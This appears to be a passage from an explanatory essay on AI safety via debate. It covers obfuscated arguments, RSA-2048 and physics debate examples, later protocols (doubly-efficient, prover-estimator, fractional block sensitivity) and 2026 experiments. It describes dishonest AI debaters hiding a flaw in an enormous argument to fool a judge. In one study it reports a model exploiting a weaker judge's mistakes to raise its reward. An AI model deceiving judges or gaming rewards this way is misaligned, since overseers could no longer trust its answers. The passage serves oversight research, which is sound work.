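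Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken also used Kempe's ideas when they proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. Kempe had shown that every map contains a country with two, three, four or five sides. If the country has two, three or four sides, any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, sometimes after swapping colours. Wilson calls an arrangement of countries with this property *reducible*. Kempe's argument that a five-sided country is reducible was wrong, so later mathematicians looked for larger reducible arrangements to replace the five-sided country. Appel and Haken assembled about 1,500, at least one of which must appear in any smallest map that needs five colours, and used 1,200 hours of computer time to work through the details.

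One early example, which George Birkhoff studied in 1913, is a diamond of four five-sided countries. The six countries around it can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 extend after suitable swaps. Proofs of this kind may make several swaps in a row, but they treat the colouring after each swap as a new case.

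## The physics debates of 2020: a flaw neither side could find

Kempe's mistake went unnoticed for eleven years, but once Heawood had drawn his map, a careful reader could see where the proof failed. In their 2020 debate experiments, Barnes and Christiano ran into a worse problem, in which both debaters could know that an argument was wrong but neither could say where. The error was hidden like the one false line in the list of numbers that supposedly don't divide 2⁶⁷ − 1.

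### How one path can stand for a whole argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

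In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither debater mentions beaches or temperatures, and the judge can ignore them, assuming that a debater with a better objection would have used it.

In a *recursive debate*, one side supports a claim with subclaims, the debate moves to one of them, and this repeats until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. The debater has to give a count for each half of the range, say 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The second count is right, so the opponent attacks the first. The debater then claims 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10, and the opponent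 attacks the second count. Eventually the debater has to name a number that isn't prime, such as 9, and the judge can see that 9 is 3 × 3.

Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds reduce a range of about a million numbers to a single number, and the judge never looks at the rest. The hope behind recursive debate was that two capable debaters could establish an enormous argument in the same way, by leading a judge through a tiny part of it.

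Such a short debate is convincing only if the opponent would have found any mistake elsewhere. Irving and colleagues' theoretical results guarantee this by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. With real debaters, the judge has to trust that the opponent knew which half to attack. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser was raising the relevant criticisms.

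### Physics experts and lay judges

In the experiments, people who understood physics argued before judges who knew little about it, much as a future AI might argue before a person who knows less than it does. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first stage, which took place at OpenAI in late 2019. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes with the debate.

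Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount, and the air weighs almost nothing. Other questions involved a circular train track and a ball on a string.

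Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with very able judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from weak parts of the argument. The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. In the 2019 version, each debater made two to four claims in at most 250 characters and then objected to the other's claims. The next round addressed one of those objections. Cross-examination kept debaters from changing the meaning of their earlier claims.

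By late 2020 a debater could also give up a small part of the score to choose where the debate went next. An honest debater who knew of a mistake could use this to steer the debate there and win the points back. A dishonest opponent of a correct argument would keep giving up points without ever reaching a mistake.

Debaters could also state probabilities, which needed careful scoring. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. Compared with the honest debater, the overconfident one then gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, which is a loss on average.

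In August 2020, Barnes offered trained honest debaters $30 an hour in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, and sought opponents for them who were "very good at argumentation and deception". The judges were online workers who had five minutes to judge the final round. Early judges were often inattentive, so the researchers began to accept only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

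### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where

The payment rule helps an honest debater reach a mistake only if the mistake is already known. This problem had come up in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. Barnes believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine.

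The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, by which the pressure in a fluid at a given height is lower where the fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, and higher pressure makes water squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw, despite having made the argument too.

The honest side could have made a simpler argument, based on perpetual motion, but the judge would then have had to compare two whole arguments about an unfamiliar subject. Debate was meant to avoid this by reducing the dispute to one small claim. Barnes and colleagues doubted that comparing whole arguments would still work in fields the judge didn't understand.

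By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought that dishonest debaters could make arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They called them *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and three conditions hold:

1. A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid.
2. The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find a flawed step.
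3. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano add that the problem for debate arises only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in the honest debater's argument. If the judge knew that the opponent would have found one, the opponent's failure to name a flaw would be good evidence that the argument was sound.

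Such arguments can arise when the parts of a question are harder to answer than the question itself. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a dishonest debater can then, with little computation, force an honest one to solve an intractable problem.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Similarly, mathematicians knew from Lucas's result that 2⁶⁷ − 1 wasn't prime, but they didn't know its factors until Cole found them.

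Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater reports that a primality test says it does, and defends the test with two claims: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and replies with two other claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
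2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

These cannot both be true, provided X isn't itself a factor. The honest debater knows this but doesn't know which claim to attack.

That is so hard because reliably picking the false claim amounts to factoring RSA-2048. If both claims are limited to numbers up to its square root, exactly one is false, because only the smaller of its two prime factors lies in that range. Somebody who could always tell which one was false would know which part of the range contained the factor. They could then choose a new X in the middle of that part and ask again. The square root is less than 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 answers would be enough to find the factor.

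Splitting the range more finely doesn't help the honest debater. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a debater who divides the range into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent can find one only by checking the intervals, so recursion saves no work. The 2020 rules let the honest debater say that each of two claims has a 50% chance of being true but that they cannot both be true. This describes the honest debater's knowledge correctly, but it doesn't tell the judge which claim is false.

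The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the primality proof, that one of its steps must be wrong but it is hard to say which. As the debate continues, each argument leads to a small claim that one side considers correct and the other considers very probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof, and the judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. The physics arguments worried the researchers more because they had no such obvious difference in how hard the flaws would be to find.

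### What the judge sees

The researchers wrote out obfuscated arguments for the iceberg, train track and ball questions as trees. Each *node* is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the nodes below it are subquestions. In one tree, answering "yes" to two subquestions was supposed to imply that something speeds up. The argument fails if the answers below a node don't imply the answer at that node, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every node. At the early branches, it wasn't clear which half of the tree contained the flaw.

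The judge has very little to go on:

| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | True | False |
| What its defender says | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument |
| What the opponent says | There is probably a flaw somewhere | There is probably a flaw somewhere |
| What a check of one step finds | It is correct | It is almost always correct |

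Barnes and Christiano also expanded two honest arguments for comparison. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half the tree expanded. At the leaves, where the branches end and the judge has to decide, the largest disagreement was over a claim that the honest debater thought about 100% likely and the dishonest debater thought 96% likely.

Such a small difference is hard for a judge to settle. A judge who is 97% sure of a true claim sides with the dishonest debater, because 97% is closer to 96% than to 100%. According to Barnes and Christiano, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

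But the difference matters a lot over a whole argument, because small uncertainties accumulate. If each of 60 claims had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be only 9%. A dishonest debater can therefore cast serious doubt on a sound argument by expressing slight doubt about each step.

A third honest argument, about a problem called "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes but had reached a leaf in only one branch. Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose if the debate ended at one of the nodes. The debater would have to rebuild that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

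### How rarely spot checks find one flaw

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, observes that when neither debater knows where the flaw is, the opponent can do no better than guess. If one step in an N-step argument is wrong, checking k different steps at random has a k/N chance of finding it. Ten checks have a 1% chance of finding the flaw in a 1,000-step argument and a 0.001% chance in a million-step argument. The opponent would have to check half the steps to have a 50% chance of finding it.

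The number of flaws makes a large difference. For 50 random checks of a 1,000-step argument, the chances are:

| Wrong steps | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | More than 99% |

The judge also learns very little when the checks find nothing. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to have one wrong step or none. If the judge checks 50 random steps and all are correct, the probability of a wrong step falls only from 50% to about 49%.

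Recursion doesn't improve these odds. In the prime-counting debate, an opponent who knew which half to attack needed 20 rounds to find a mistake among about a million numbers. An opponent who guesses in every round has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of reaching a single wrong leaf. It would take about 727,000 such debates to have an even chance of finding that leaf once.

Having several errors in a tree this size helps the opponent only a little. Barnes and colleagues point out that each random choice between two halves rules out about half of the remaining errors. With eight errors, three random choices leave one on average, and 17 rounds remain. The opponent's chance of ending at an error is therefore 1 in 131,072.

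Spot checks work if the conclusion can be false only when many steps are false. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice cites two-thirds of the papers as meeting that standard. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really do, so at least a quarter of those she cites must be wrong or fail to support the claim. One random check catches a bad paper at least a quarter of the time, and ten checks catch one about 94% of the time. But if Alice cites only 50 out of 99 papers, one bad paper is enough to overturn the claim, and her opponent has to check all 50.

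### Small arguments and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument in a debate if it is small enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind, and they had no solution.

If the judge's side can check most of the steps, it doesn't need an elaborate debate. Both debaters could write out their complete arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. But this works only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano had originally hoped to verify exponentially longer arguments, which in complexity theory would mean reaching the class NEXP. They now thought that debaters with realistic computing power could establish only conclusions in MA, a much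 more modest class, in which one party writes out a proof of reasonable length and a checker that may use random choices verifies it.

An expert can know an answer but be unable to find the flaw in an argument against it. Barnes and Christiano attribute this to experts' reliance on concepts and instincts that a lay judge doesn't share. An experienced physicist may see at once that energy is conserved, so the answer must be no. But an argument in terms a layperson can follow may have hundreds of steps about forces and pressures, and the physicist can't tell by instinct which of them is false. Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts can often justify 90% confidence in an answer, but can much less often quickly write down an argument that gives a layperson the same confidence.

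In AI training, a model could therefore win debates with a false answer even when its opponent knew it was false. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate might fail to match the result of a complete examination of the argument. Such an examination would expose the flaw but would not be feasible.

### How common are such arguments?

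The experimental evidence is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can produce these arguments at will. The researchers had made up some examples, looked them over and judged that someone could become good at it with practice. They hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that obfuscation had emerged naturally in this work and that debaters would probably tend towards it in some settings. The two-pipes debate of 2019 shows that a person can make such an argument without intending to. But neither that debate nor the 2020 work gives much idea of how often AI systems would produce such arguments in training.

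Obfuscated arguments may also be hard to make for most false claims. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter pointed out that such an argument must spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. This is easy with factors, which could be almost anywhere in a huge range, but a lie about most other subjects might soon lead to a contradiction. The commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see whether something prevents it.

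A reply distinguished a weaker form of the problem that is probably common. If Alice says she has found the cheapest flight to Rome, she may know that a longer search could find a cheaper one. Bob can expose this if he gets more time to search, and the judge can check whether the answer depends on who had more time. In factoring, by contrast, someone who has searched half the range without success has no partial result to show the judge, so extra time helps only if it is enough to find the factor.

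Obfuscated arguments are long, depend on every part being right, and differ from the reasons that led the debater to the answer. These features might help a judge recognise them, but Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can have them too. An honest physicist who relied on instinct has to replace it with explicit steps for the judge, and the resulting argument may be just as long and depend just as much on every step.

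An expert may still find an obfuscated argument suspicious. The honest debater could then start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated, but would have to give reasons that the judge can assess. A claim such as "In my experience, problems like this are simpler in terms of energy" may be true but impossible to prove in a debate. Barnes could sometimes sense that a mechanics argument looked wrong, but told Filan that in quantum physics, "I have no idea what reasonable argument strategies are".

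A cautious judge could reject every long argument that one mistake would overturn. This would keep out obfuscated arguments, but it would also reject honest ones like the iceberg trees. Later debate rules also reject some honest arguments, so their usefulness depends on how often an honest debater can find an argument for the same conclusion that is less easily overturned.

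## Debate rules that reject fragile arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Later researchers built these conditions into the rules of debate. Under their rules, some correct arguments lose, but a dishonest debater can no longer win by hiding one false step in an enormous argument tree. Below, Alice defends an answer and Bob is her opponent.

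### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) no longer uses recursion. Alice must write out every step of her argument in a form that people could check given enough time. Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and a human judges only that step. The method assumes that both debaters can predict human judgments accurately, so an honest Bob can test every step without asking anyone.

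One of the paper's examples is a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Every sentence has to be right, but experts can't read every contract that a model drafts in training. Under the protocol, the amount of text a person has to judge doesn't grow with the length of the contract. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The same holds when human judgments vary at random, and the researchers checked that theorem in Lean.

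An error can't stay hidden under these rules. Someone defending Mersenne's claim about 2⁶⁷ − 1 would have to write out the whole list of primes that supposedly don't divide it. A computer playing Bob could then test each line and point to the false one. The equivalent list for RSA-2048 would be far too long to write.

Under these rules, honest arguments that are too long to write out also lose, even though recursive debate was meant to make such arguments usable. In a debate about a computer program, for example, the programmer would have to explain every piece of the code in advance, including the pieces nobody doubts.

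### Making Alice name the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursion in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*. Alice is the prover. Bob is the estimator, and he never has to say where a mistake is. A round goes like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right.
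4. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round.

After the last round, a human judges the claim that remains. If Alice said that Bob's figure was too low, she scores the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the figure. If she said it was too high, she scores the figure minus the truth. Bob's score is the negative of hers. Earlier rounds have no human verdict, so the rules compare Bob's figure for a claim with what his figures for its subclaims imply. Alice scores if the two disagree in the direction she predicted, and the stakes rise with each round.

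Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to its square root, and splits the range into ten parts. Both debaters know that one part contains a factor, but not which. If all ten are equally likely, Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can pick a part and say that 90% is too low. If the human then judges that subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" doesn't help her either. In the 2020 debates, a dishonest debater could win because neither side could find the flaw, but under these rules Alice can't expect to gain when neither side knows where it is.

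*Soundness* is the guarantee that Alice doesn't benefit from lying. Whatever strategy she chooses, Bob has one that needs comparable computing power and produces figures she can't distinguish from the truth. This holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on a particular one. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method for constructing him needs the correct answers at every stage, so nobody could run it in practice.

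The debaters must also know roughly the same things. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) described the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the result assumes debaters with the same heuristics, and would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model.

### Why some correct arguments lose

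The matching guarantee for an honest Alice is called *completeness*. If Bob denies a true claim, he can give accurate figures for its subclaims, which contradict his denial, or inaccurate ones, in which case Alice moves the debate to the least accurate one. Eventually either Bob switches to the truth or the human gives a verdict, and Alice gains from the mismatch. Because the stakes have risen by then, her gain outweighs everything she lost before.

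This fails if Bob can spread his error over many steps. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. Bob claims that exactly one step is false but says he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his denial of the conclusion, and each is off by only 0.01, which is all Alice can gain by attacking one step. If that step rests on 100 others, Bob can do the same again, and his error on each falls to 0.0001.

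Bob could give the same figures, and be right, about a false argument that splits RSA-2048's possible factors into 100 ranges. His figures alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a sound argument with 100 necessary steps from an unsound one with a hidden error, and the protocol gives Alice almost nothing in either case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety.

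To win, an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, in which small errors about the subclaims cause only limited errors about the conclusion. She can sometimes make one by giving several pieces of evidence for each point and letting the majority decide. Researchers who pool medical studies check for a similar kind of stability by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the result changes.

A majority of independent sources is much more reliable than one source, but three newspapers that reprinted the same agency report are no better than one. The protocol doesn't check whether sources are independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a judge could. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, uses a standard statistical formula to calculate that if the errors of each pair of sources have a correlation of just 0.01, no number of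 sources is worth more than 100 independent ones.

### The error in the first definition of stability

Correlation also undermined the original theorem. The first version of the paper defined stability with *conditional* probabilities, which are Bob's probabilities for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. An argument was stable if the conclusion's probability barely changed even if all these probabilities were slightly off. Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrated the idea with an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies, say, 95% confidence in the main claim.

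An argument decided by majority vote shows what this missed. Suppose a claim counts as true if at least 50 of 99 subclaims are true, and all 99 are. If Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, independently of the rest, the chance that 50 or more are false is practically zero, so the argument looks extremely stable.

But Bob can instead say that there is a 90% chance that all 99 are true and a 10% chance that all are false. Each subclaim is still 90% likely to be true, but the conclusion has a 10% chance of being false. If the first subclaim is true, Bob's figures for the others are exactly right. They are badly wrong only if the first is false, and the debate considers that case only one time in ten, because a random draw from Bob's own figures picks the case. The old definition covered only figures that were nearly right in every case, including the rare ones. Alice couldn't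 rely on having a chance to expose the large errors, so the main theorem failed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the paper in July 2026 by using *marginal* probabilities instead. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being true, averaged over all the possible answers to the others. Alice works out these probabilities from Bob's figures and attacks the one furthest from the truth. An argument now has stability ρ (the Greek letter rho) if

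error in the conclusion's probability ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim's probability,

however the errors occur together. In the vote, Bob's figures imply that 9.9 subclaims are false on average. The chance that at least 50 are false can then be at most 9.9/50, or 19.8%, so ρ is 1.98.

The repaired definition gives a weaker guarantee because errors may all occur together. It never ensures that they shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion, and ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that can change. The protocol compensates by multiplying the stakes by ρ in each round. When an argument needs all q of its subclaims, ρ is q, and the inequality becomes a case of the rule that a conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties.

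### Choosing which subclaim to check

The corrected ρ is a quantity that computer scientists already knew as *fractional block sensitivity*. Li and colleagues built a simpler protocol on it in October 2026. Bob checks how fragile Alice's argument is, and if it isn't too fragile, he picks a subclaim at random. He doesn't estimate probabilities.

Their example was a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. The fewer papers Alice counts in its favour, the fewer mistakes it takes to overturn the claim, and the less likely a random check of one paper she counts is to find a mistake:

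| Papers Alice counts, out of 99 | Fewest mistakes if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a mistake | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 1.98 |

In each row, ρ is one divided by the chance that a check succeeds. If the rules limit ρ to 4, Alice has to count at least 66 papers. With 65, ρ is 65/16, just over 4, so she loses at once, even if her count is right.

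Fractional block sensitivity extends this to arguments whose subclaims aren't equally important. A set of Alice's answers is *critical* if changing all of them would change the conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every critical set must add up to at least 1. The weights are chosen to make their total, ρ, as small as possible. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

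In the example of Ben's shopping trip, the conclusion was that the shop is open and that Ben has cash or a card. Changing the answer about the shop overturns the conclusion, so that subclaim needs a weight of 1. Changing the answers about cash and card together also overturns it, so they can have a weight of one half each. The subclaim about rain is irrelevant and gets a weight of zero. The weights add up to 2, so ρ is 2. Bob checks the shop half the time, the cash a quarter of the time and the card a quarter of the time. If the conclusion is false, either the shop is closed, or Ben has neither cash nor a card. Either way, Bob has at least a 50% chance of picking a false subclaim. If he picked among all four subclaims equally, he would have only a 25% chance of finding that the shop is closed.

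The same reasoning works for any argument. If Alice's conclusion is false, then correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so those answers form a critical set. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. He only needs to know how the conclusion depends on Alice's answers to do this, even if he can't tell which ones are wrong.

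### How much work the rule saves

In a full debate, Alice splits the chosen subclaim in turn, and this repeats for d levels until a human judges a single question. If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob follows a wrong answer all the way down with a chance of at least 1/ρ × 1/ρ × …, or 1/ρᵈ. The chance is small, but repeating the debate raises it. Checking everything would instead mean judging all qᵈ questions at the bottom of the tree, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With 99 subclaims and ρ = 4, the numbers are:

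| Levels (d) | All questions (99ᵈ) | ρᵈ (4ᵈ) | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | 191 |
| 5 | About 9.5 billion | 1,024 | 3,067 |

Each debate takes one human judgment. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with a single judgment, but the debaters would have to work through all qᵈ questions themselves.

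The new protocol also gives a better guarantee than prover-estimator debate. It works for each individual question instead of on average, and being honest is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on Alice's. The new protocol still requires an honest Alice to know the right answer to every subclaim in her tree, and the tree has to stay below the limit on ρ at every split.

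Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which means that it can ask questions and get answers but can't examine how people reach them. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different. Then a checker that may be wrong with probability at most e, under 50%, needs at least

(1 − 2e) × ρᵈ

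human judgments. For three levels with ρ = 4 and a 5% error rate, that is 58. The bound applies even if the checker sees the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help.

The proof uses a set of bottom-level answers that would overturn the conclusion if they all changed, but the checker is unlikely to look at any of them. If the checker asks m questions, the chance that it asks about any answer in this set is at most m/ρᵈ. If it asks about none of them, it gives the same verdict whether the conclusion is true or false.

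### Proofs are the hardest case

In an ordinary proof, every necessary step is a critical set by itself, because one false step leaves the conclusion unproved. Each of the q subclaims therefore needs a weight of 1, so ρ = q, ρᵈ = qᵈ, and the protocol saves nothing.

For example, a proof of 1,024 steps can be split into halves ten times. Each split has two subclaims, both necessary, so ρ is 2 and ρᵈ is 1,024. If one step is false, a single debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, the same as picking a step at random. By the lower bound, any checker with a 5% error rate needs at least 922 judgments, so it has to examine about nine-tenths of the proof.

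Li and colleagues think the restriction is natural for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgments, where people should distrust any conclusion that one piece of evidence can overturn. That's reasonable for a survey of social-science papers but less convincing for mathematics, where people can often judge a step with near certainty and a proof is supposed to depend on every step.

The guarantee also covers only hidden errors. It assumes that Alice's subclaims, if right, settle the main claim, and that a human can easily verify this at each split. The argument about Maya's lamp would break that assumption. "The shop delivers within three days" and "Monday is three days after Friday" are both true on a suitable reading, so Bob could check either one and find nothing wrong. Somebody has to notice at the split that "days" has two meanings. The rules allow the judge to reject a split that is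 hard to verify, but they don't help the judge notice a change of meaning.

### Barnes's reply

Beth Barnes, who had led the 2020 experiments with Christiano, replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post in June 2025. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. The paper's title, which begins "Avoiding Obfuscation", was therefore somewhat misleading.

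Barnes thought the problem might be manageable if it rarely comes up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most false claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. The people who debated in 2020 may have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any human translations. It might identify the right translation without having an argument that people could follow.

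The other possibility is a protocol that tests whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one. Honest and dishonest arguments about RSA-2048 differ in this way, since a flaw in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Prover-estimator debate rejects any long argument in which every step is necessary, without using this difference. In Barnes's view, it therefore didn't solve the examples that had raised the problem.

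Irving agreed with Barnes and said experiments since the original paper had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the 2025 safety case sketch, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds. The result showed that an honest Bob can defeat obfuscated arguments with moderate computing power, so the problem affects only whether honest arguments win. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

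Pfau also argued that current models already apply much of what they learn on checkable questions to questions that are harder to check. If so, debate doesn't have to establish every answer from scratch, and its value depends on how much reliability it adds for the training it requires. This is a fair point about practice, but it doesn't resolve Barnes's objection about which arguments a judge can trust.

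Li and colleagues strengthened Barnes's case with a lower bound, published more than a year later, showing that better rules of the same kind can't admit fragile arguments efficiently. They suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which resembles Barnes's second possibility, or finding some other way around the black-box assumption. In complexity theory, protocols become much more powerful when they can use the code of the computation they are checking, but nobody has such code for human judgment.

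### Experiments with debating models in 2026

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Their main experiments used two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on questions about long passages. Larger models judged the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

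Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, not just to scale. Their transcript suggests a simpler problem, because the 3-billion-parameter prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's figures stayed near 50%. They also kept the debates short to save computing time. They say they didn't measure obfuscation, and their models failed to learn even without a deliberately hidden flaw. The experiment is therefore evidence that the protocol is hard to train with small models, but it provides little evidence about hidden errors.

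*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested short debates without recursion. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem was right. In three of five pairings, the judge was clearly more accurate when it also heard from a critic than when it heard only from the model that wrote the solution. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just repeating it. With only five pairings, this is still a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier problem, because when an error is hidden, the critic has no specific criticism for the judge to check.

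Debate can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

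The researchers gave the critic a word limit of up to 150 words. Without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer criticism. A short criticism is enough to point out a specific mistake, such as a wrong sign, but a critic that knows only that the solution contains a mistake can't show the judge where it is. The judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so a solution with a faulty step and a correct answer counted as a success.

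Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In the single-judge debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Their accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Results for AI judges were mixed. With no assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

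The human result is encouraging on persuasion because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. But 57.6% is far below the 90% the 2020 researchers aimed for. In the 2025 discussion, Barnes had asked for experiments with well-trained judges and very reliable results, because a method can beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin and still be too unreliable to use.

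None of these four experiments planted a flaw that neither debater could find, so they can't show how often models would produce one or whether the new rules would stop it. Pfau had suggested testing whether honest debaters can usually find stable arguments. In this test, two debaters would read a textbook proof that the judge can't see and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so checking its steps wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural for a textbook, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

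## What process reward models and error taxonomies record

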